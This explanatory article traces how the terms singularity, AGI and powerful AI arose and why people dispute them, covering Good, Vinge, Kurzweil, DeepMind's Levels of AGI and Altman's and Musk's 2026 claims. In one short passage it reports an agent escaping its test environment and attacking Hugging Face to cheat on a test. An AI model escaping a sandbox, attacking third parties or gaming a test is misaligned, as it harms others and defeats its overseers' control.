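# What "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "powerful AI" mean, and why their users disagree

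## What the terms name and where they came from

The singularity is a supposed point or period when change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works on its own for long periods and runs in millions of fast copies.

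None of these terms has an agreed threshold, meaning a line that a system must cross before the term applies to it. In 2026 this became a public quarrel. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a new model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", while other researchers told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that today's machines do not yet qualify. Money and law depend on the answer too. The pursuit of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment, and some government strategies already refer to it, so that the choice of definition could change how officials apply them, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's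 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

### The history of the words

"Singularity" is the oldest of the three terms. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann*, a memorial of his friend, a founder of game theory and modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and it is unclear from the memoir which of them chose the metaphor.

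The word "singularity" is a mathematician's metaphor. An essential singularity is a point at which a function has no limit, finite or infinite; the function e^(1/z) has one at zero. Arbitrarily close to that point, the function takes values near every complex number, so its behaviour nearby is no guide to what happens there. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann forecast political events by a sort of "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known, which fails at a singularity. Ulam's sentence is about technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later tied the word to machines more intelligent than people, drawing on I. J. Good's 1965 idea that such machines would design still better ones.

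AI researchers, meanwhile, wanted a name for their field's original goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. "Human-level AI" was the plain name for this, but it gives only a standard of comparison, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". "Strong AI" had a different problem, which was that it had two meanings. The philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis, which he attacked, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Kurzweil used it for something very close to what people now call AGI, which concerns a machine's performance and not whether it has a mind.

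The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997) used the term for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He did not require them to be conscious, only able to replace human brains in work that ranged from running a mine to planning a battle.

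That paper already contains some of the present dispute. Gubrud argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since it would not tire and copies of it would not need twenty years of schooling. Gubrud also thought real systems would likely resemble people only roughly and would bypass human equivalence altogether. If so, nobody should expect a day when a machine is exactly as able as a person.

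The phrase spread from a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, not from Gubrud's paper. The book's working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel calls too edgy in the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), since narrow AI is real AI too. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel only some years later. The editors could have used "strong AI", but philosophers already used that term in Searle's sense, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

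At this stage AGI was the name of a field. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, used it for research that explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. Researchers could work in the field before any machine had passed a test, so the people who popularised the term had little need to say exactly where AGI begins. Goertzel had doubts about the word "general", because no real-world intelligence is totally general. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term was an attempt to get back to AI's original goal after years of work on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was in AI research at the time, called it "a pejorative" for everyone else's work.

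Companies then adopted AGI as a target, as OpenAI did in its 2018 charter, so they needed a way to tell when they had reached it. The term has also shifted towards more capable systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI today mean what he would call superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

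Amodei's term is partly a reaction to this. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term loaded with "sci-fi baggage and hype", and offered "powerful AI" instead, listing the properties such a system would have. He repeated the list in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Goertzel had made a similar complaint about "strong AI" some twenty years earlier, because other people had already given that phrase their own meanings.

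### A capability, an effect or a process

Some of the disagreement arises because the terms name different kinds of things. A term can name a capability (what a system can do), an effect (what happens in the world because of the system), or a process (a course of change over time).

The term AGI usually refers to a capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and adds that its measure does not directly predict automation. But some people define AGI by its effects. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists two such definitions, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. It also includes the related idea of transformative AI, which is defined entirely by its effect, a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution.

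"Powerful AI" is also a capability term, but unusually, its definition includes how many copies run and how fast, which depend on the owner's hardware as much as on the model. Amodei treats the effects separately. Most of his essay is a guess at what would happen in the five to ten years after AI reaches the threshold.

The singularity is a process, or a moment within one. A single system cannot, by definition, accelerate history, because only a series of events can show acceleration. Ulam's version also includes an effect, which is that human affairs could not continue as before.

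One of these can occur without the others. A company might build a system that passes every test of Hendrycks and colleagues but never release it, so the capability would exist without affecting world economic growth. Another might earn $100 billion from AI that is superb at placing advertisements but can do nothing else. Amodei expects powerful AI but rejects "the Singularity", which in his essay means a world transformed within seconds or days. He argues that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the experimenter.

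These claims also need different evidence. Tests can in principle settle a claim about capability soon after a release. Effects appear later, in company accounts or growth statistics, and someone must still show that AI caused them. A claim about a process needs measurements from several dates, and people can disagree for years about the shape of a trend that is still under way. Brockman and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made different kinds of claim, and either could be right and the other wrong. Brockman was talking about one system when he told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Clark was talking about a trend, AI starting to work at the frontier of science over the course of a year, when he wrote that the world is in the early stages of the singularity (Clark, 2026, *Import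 AI 477*).

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models with other software around them. A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, the program predicts the next word of a passage, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the settings slightly to make the correct word more likely. Over a vast quantity of text, the program learns far more than grammar, because correctly continuing "the capital of Peru is" requires a fact and correctly continuing a half-finished sum requires something like arithmetic. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. After that, the settings normally stay fixed, so what a user types affects the reply but does not change the model.

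An agent is a system that uses a model to act. The software around the model, which testers call a harness, runs the model's output as a command (click this button, run this code), returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task is done or the model stops without finishing it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman was launching, is an example. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) says that it works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. In the company's demo video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

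A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions and a count of the right answers. Developers have also given models tests meant for people, such as the bar exam. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that a machine with a good score may still be unable to do what a person with a similar score can do. The test questions may have been in the machine's training data, and it may combine superhuman strengths with weaknesses that no human lawyer would have. Inferring wider ability from a test score is fair for people, because those who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common element the "g factor", and Goertzel liked the term AGI partly because it echoed this. Some psychologists doubt that the g factor exists, and Alison Gopnik of Berkeley denies that general intelligence exists in machines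 or in people.

### What a threshold has to fix

Anyone who wants to say that a system has crossed the threshold must first settle the eight questions listed below. Even with only two options for each, there are 256 possible thresholds, and a single system could pass half of them.

- The comparator is the human or group against whom one measures the system. Hendrycks and colleagues take a well-educated adult, and Amodei takes a Nobel Prize winner. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults and worse than most lawyers passes or fails according to this choice alone.

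- One also has to say which tasks count. Gubrud had industrial and military operations in mind, OpenAI's charter speaks of economically valuable work, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Breadth is a separate matter from skill, as Agüera y Arcas's argument in Musser brings out: a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate.

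- Then there is the share of those tasks. OpenAI's charter has "most", METR has "the vast majority", and Gubrud had "essentially any". A system that can do 60% of the work passes the first and fails the other two. Even 60% is ambiguous until someone decides whether to count occupations, hours or wages.

- Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. It will then complete a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Fried raised this doubt about Astra on the day of its release: nobody yet knew how well it would do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

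- Autonomy is how long the system can work without help. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has very little. Amodei asks for tasks of hours, days or weeks, done as a smart employee would do them, with a question to the boss where necessary. METR sets the bar at complex projects that last months.

- Cost and speed decide whether a capability is of any practical use. A system that does an accountant's job at twice an accountant's price has the ability and will replace few accountants. Amodei builds speed into the definition, at roughly 10 to 100 times the human rate. OpenAI's charter mentions neither.

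- Some definitions demand learning after training. A new employee knows the habits of the office after a month, whereas a model with fixed settings starts afresh unless its harness keeps notes. Hendrycks and colleagues make the storage of new long-term memories one of ten equally weighted abilities, and they gave both GPT-4 and the GPT-5 of 2025 a score of zero on it. On their scale a system that was perfect at everything else would stop at 90%, short of AGI. A definition in terms of finished work need not mention learning at all.

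- Last, does the system need a body? Minsky's machine had to grease a car. The "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is for a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Common definitions lost this physical side, Mitchell told Scientific American, once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills on purpose. Amodei's powerful AI has no body either, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, so it might get the coffee made if the stranger happened to own a suitable robot.

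## Three meanings of the singularity

People who argue over whether the singularity has begun often have different events in mind. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word found in the literature. Some are rare, such as the idea that progress will become infinite on a particular date. Three are common: an intelligence explosion, usually attributed to the statistician I. J. Good; a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, usually attributed to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge; and accelerating change, usually attributed to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

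### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

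The online library organism.earth ends Good's passage there, but the original, as quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good still wanted someone to build the machine early, and wrote that human survival depended on this. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

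The definition is stricter than the argument requires. Only one activity, designing machines, drives the explosion, so a machine that was far better than people at AI research and useless at everything else would be enough to start it. The argument also doesn't specify how large each improvement is. If improvements get harder for each new generation of machines to make, the machines keep getting better without an explosion.

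### Vinge's horizon

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote the better-known essay ten years later, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good and asked what people could know about the world after it. He thought the best analogy was with evolution. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, whereas people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from animals, and that people would then have to discard their existing models of the world. He suspected that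 science fiction writers had felt this first, because their job is to extrapolate. They had once set their wildest futures millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users; a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought networks and interfaces were very likely the easier routes. The first three depend largely on hardware, and its steady improvement was his main reason for expecting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.

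Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, there would be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He also thought speed alone was not enough. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind. He thought it would be hard to describe, but he did predict that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

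### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Kurzweil, who gives the singularity a date, defined it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and has an "impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). The change would affect everything from business models to death.

He expects this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg summarises. Each stage of evolution or technology produces better methods, which help create the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. As a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself rises. When one approach reaches its limit, as shrinking transistors eventually must, another replaces it and growth continues.

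Kurzweil used such curves to predict dates. He expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and humans and computers to merge around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Unlike Good, who pictured machines leaving human intelligence behind, Kurzweil expects people to advance with the machines through brain-computer interfaces.

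An exponential curve, however, has no special point. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, whether the ten years start in 1965 or in 2035, and the future looks steep and the past flat from every point on the curve. The curve's shape therefore can't show when the singularity starts, so Kurzweil needs a level that matters for some other reason, such as the level at which computers match people.

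### Where the claims support each other and where they conflict

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), who belongs to the intelligence explosion camp, sorted ideas about the singularity into the same three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. |
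| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only an equally smart mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges towards physical limits. |

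The core claims support each other. Accelerating technology brings smarter-than-human minds sooner, those minds speed technology up further, and either development makes the future stranger. But the strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example is a person who extends Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. On the strong horizon claim, that person is trying to outguess a mind beyond human understanding. On the strong explosion claim, the curve is wrong because it comes from a time when human brains did the research, and progress would be much faster once machines did it. The strong explosion and horizon claims also contradict each other, since anyone who forecasts a surge to the physical limits is predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

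Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and a merger of humans and machines in 2045. The first forecast is consistent with a horizon past which prediction fails, because it only predicts when the horizon arrives. Vinge made the same kind of forecast from the same kind of hardware trend. The second forecast is harder to reconcile with a horizon, because it assumes that the old curve will still hold after machines at least as clever as people have been at work for sixteen years.

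The strong horizon claim seems only partly true. Yudkowsky illustrated it with chess, arguing that to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. That is right about the moves, but a spectator who barely knew the rules could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat the local club champion, just from knowing that it was trying to win. People may likewise be able to predict some things about superhuman minds if they know what those minds are trying to do, which is far from certain with future AI.

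The strong explosion claim depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to, on average, much as a nuclear chain reaction depends on how many further fissions each fission causes. If 100 improvements lead to 110 more, and those to 121, growth continues until it meets some outside limit. If 100 lead to 90, and those to 81, the total approaches 1,000 and the process dies out. Both cases are feedback loops, so evidence that AI helps to improve AI supports the core claim but doesn't settle the strong one.

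Vinge's event, the arrival of superhuman machines, could happen without any acceleration, and so without Kurzweil's curve or Good's explosion. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's, in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises in a straight line. Suppose that people score between 100 and 110 on some scale and that a machine starts at zero and gains five points a year. It is worse than everybody for twenty years, then overtakes everybody within the next two. The change looks sudden to the people it passes, even though the machine improves at a constant rate.

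Most people who use the word do not distinguish its meanings. Sandberg found several of them in Vinge's own essay, and Yudkowsky complained that people mash them up into "Singularity paste". Quiroz-Gutierrez, for instance, attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, but that idea is much closer to Vinge's.

### Altman's three statements

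In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In physics an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. Altman did not explain what it stood for. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took it to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay gives this reading some support, since he thought people were already using AI to do AI research faster. But he conceded that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which makes it a possible beginning of the singularity in Good's sense.

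In Vinge's sense of "singularity", a horizon beyond which people can't predict the future, the essay contradicts itself by making forecasts. Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots that do real-world tasks, and he was confident that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The prediction for 2026 came true. By August OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That correct forecast is a reason to doubt that anyone had crossed Vinge's horizon when Altman made it.

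His use of the word best fits accelerating change. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly", along "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point, including 1925, so its shape is no reason to think that a takeoff started lately. Critics at the time mostly attacked the word "gentle". The blogger thezvi objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that by default things would not be fine, and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) mocked the idea that AI is "all upside".

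Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. ABC News described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. By that standard, Altman's statement was premature. Axios noted in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, though parts of the self-improvement loop were starting to emerge.

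Others judged the claim by their own definitions. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had escaped their sandbox, but they were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Loss of control is separate from all three older meanings. Good's docile machine would cause an intelligence explosion while under human control, and people can lose control of software that is not intelligent, such as a computer virus.

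The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the most systematic reply, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defined the word, then tried several definitions himself. He argued that people could still switch AI off, had not merged with it, and could still see some way into the future. To check whether Good's machine existed, he took ten tasks from a bet about what AI would be able to do, and counted no more than two that current AI could perform. He was writing soon after Altman's July remark and before the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, so the count may be out of date. It is also better evidence about Good's definition than about the explosion, because skill at designing AI would be enough to cause an explosion.

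*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December, on another podcast, Altman agreed with "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said that we were already in it, so he had changed either his mind or the meaning of the word. His other remarks suggest that the meaning had moved towards Vinge's. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", and that he spoke of the moment when "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as still to come. If people can still predict the future and full RSI has not begun, the July statement was false in both Vinge's sense and Good's.

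"On the eve" may be true in both, but only later events can show whether it is. Altman takes a moderate view of the horizon. He found the order of inventions "very unpredictable" but the trend "certain", and he felt able to predict the end of the common cold. He also thinks, unlike Vinge, that limits could work. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures someone else gets there first.

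### Musk's statements

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla, has been declaring the singularity since January 2026. In a podcast that month he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and, unusually, defined it, as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse (2026) reported the interview alongside xAI's new $20 billion funding round). Kurzweil's definition requires more than irreversibility, which is also hard to check while the supposed change is only starting. Good's definition clearly did not apply, since Musk himself said at Davos the same month that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next (*Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, The Star, 2026).

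At the end of January Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to each other. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, cautioned that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. Moltbook resembles one of Vinge's four routes, in which a computer network wakes up as a superhuman intelligence, but its agents were discussing more ordinary matters, such as how to automate Android phones.

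In July, Musk wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." He did not claim that AI was superhuman at everything, and machines have been superhuman at some things, such as arithmetic, for decades. On 22 November he dropped the qualification and wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item that the forum user srmanuel (2026) reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity*. If that were true, it would meet both Good's definition and Vinge's condition. Two weeks later, Altman still placed models much smarter than people in the future. Musk had also written "Welcome to the singularity" about Tesla's driving software, for which he claimed a 25-fold gain in safety. Safer driving software does not design better AI or make the future unpredictable, so he may use the phrase for any impressive advance.

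His record gives little reason to trust the announcement. Electrek (2026) notes that he predicted AGI for 2025 and, when it didn't arrive, moved the date to 2026.

If "singularity" means accelerating change, we are "in the singularity", but we have been for a very long time. As Yudkowsky observed, change was faster in 2007 than it had been 500 years before, and faster 500 years before than 5,000 years before. Kurzweil's full definition, in which human life is transformed and people merge with machines, has not been met. Other heads of AI companies have chosen safer words. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed us "in the foothills of the singularity", wording that Marcus preferred. Axios reports that Amodei talks of "the AI exponential", which describes the curve without mentioning a singularity.

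But agreeing on a definition would not end the argument. After Altman's July remark, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) described two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on whether the world had passed it.

### Vinge's thirty-year forecast

Whether Vinge got the date wrong depends on which of his statements is judged, and not all of their deadlines have passed. In the body of the essay, he wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, by March 2023, and that was wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before the deadline, but GPT-4 did not match people in every area. It was not even weakly superhuman, because running it faster would not have given it abilities it lacked, such as storing new long-term memories.

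Vinge must have meant more by "superhuman" than a person with a good computer, so counting such a person doesn't make his predicted date correct, even though close links between people and computers were one of his routes. He wrote that a PhD with a workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in 1993, yet he would still have been surprised to see the event before 2005.

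The abstract contains a weaker forecast, that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". It is too early to judge this forecast, because people can have the means without having used them. If the methods and chips of 2023 turn out to be sufficient, given enough money and data centres, Vinge was right, though nobody could have known it at the time. Altman leaned towards this view in 2025 when he wrote that the insights behind GPT-4 and a later model, o3, "will take us very far". If superhuman AI needs some further idea, such as a way for models to keep learning after training, Vinge was wrong.

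He also said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast could still prove right, and on the evidence of 2026 it looks a good deal more plausible than it did for most of the time since he made it.

Vinge's abstract also says that the human era would end "shortly after" people had the means to create superhuman intelligence. He expected the post-human era to begin within a month or two of the singularity, or even within a day or two. If his singularity had arrived in July 2026, when Altman said that we were in it, the human era should have ended by the autumn. In December people were still running the AI companies, and one of them went on a podcast and asked for limits.

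## AGI as a match for the human mind

Unlike the singularity, AGI could in principle be tested for in a single system. Many researchers would call a system an AGI if it can do the range of mental work that people do, about as well as they do it. Others object that a machine could have all of those skills and still be unable to learn a new one, so they define intelligence by how well a system learns.

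### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known scheme for measuring breadth. It sorts systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
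| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | not yet achieved (this would be superintelligence) |

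The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with the prose of people literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated it an Emerging AGI. They revised the paper in September 2025 without rating any newer systems. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cites the revision as evidence that AI has not got past "emerging", but the ratings in it were two years old.

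Morris and colleagues judge a system only by what it can do, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor a human way of thinking. They don't require physical tasks, but they do require metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything it might have to do. A system that could do the work qualifies even if nobody uses it.

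The scheme's levels can accommodate rival definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, were describing what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. Shane Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, fits Competent AGI best. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a machine can do but set their thresholds for AGI up to three levels apart.

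The scheme can't yet settle whether a system is an AGI, because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since no person is good at everything either. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. These two rules can conflict, so sceptics and enthusiasts could disagree about a system that passed 970 of 1,000 tasks, with sceptics citing the 30 failures and enthusiasts the 97% pass rate.

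Dividing generality into only two columns is crude. A system that could do all legal work and nothing else would be far broader than Deep Blue and far narrower than a lawyer, who can also cook and drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), therefore grade generality in five levels. They also note that generality alone does not transform society. Economists who study general-purpose technologies expect them to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions that make them more useful.

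### Compared with whom?

A percentile depends on the group of people being compared, and Google DeepMind's researchers have chosen different groups in three papers, all co-authored by Legg. The 2023 paper used adults with the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI, although Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult.

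The difference is small for tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a friend's face, and very large for specialised ones, such as drafting contracts. Todd prefers the skilled group because employers do not hire people at random. That is a good reason if one cares about jobs, but it makes the standard superhuman in breadth, since no single person has the combined skills of a median lawyer, a median bookkeeper and a median Portuguese translator.

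In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything, because people differ by culture, schooling and tools, and nobody has agreed on the tasks or on how to combine the results. Human ability is also specialised, since people fail at large sums that any computer can do. These points are true, but they show only that the phrase is incomplete. "Better than half of this sample on these tasks" is testable once somebody has chosen the sample and the tasks.

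In setting a human standard, the choice of tools matters as much as the choice of people. A reader of Todd's essay commented that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Genewein and colleagues call the human standard a moving target for this reason, and fix it at what individual people can do today. Burnell and colleagues would give the people in the sample the same tools as the machine. They admit that allowing tools can spoil a test, because a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search rather than remember.

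### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the list of tasks that "Levels of AGI" lacks. They took it from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of about a century of research on mental tests. Psychologists gave many tests to many people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges the results as a hierarchy of abilities, with narrow ones such as induction beneath broad ones such as reasoning. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory to some degree.

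Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points, and defined AGI as a total of 100. They published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
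| On-the-spot reasoning | problems that familiar methods don't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
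| Speed | doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas and GPT-5 in only one, long-term memory storage. This is tested with questions such as "What was on our grocery list?", asked some time after the model saw the list. The narrower scores include more zeros. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus but none for musical judgment, which includes telling which of two notes is higher. It also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

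Developers can work around some of these gaps. They can put a whole code base into the model's input so it doesn't have to remember anything, or connect the model to a search engine so it doesn't have to rely on its own recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give an illusion of generality, because very long inputs are expensive and do not scale to work that depends on weeks of experience. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging what a system does, however it does it, supports counting the workarounds. If a model with a good filing system remembers the grocery list every time, it is hard to see why the filing system shouldn't count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that the same model then becomes more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

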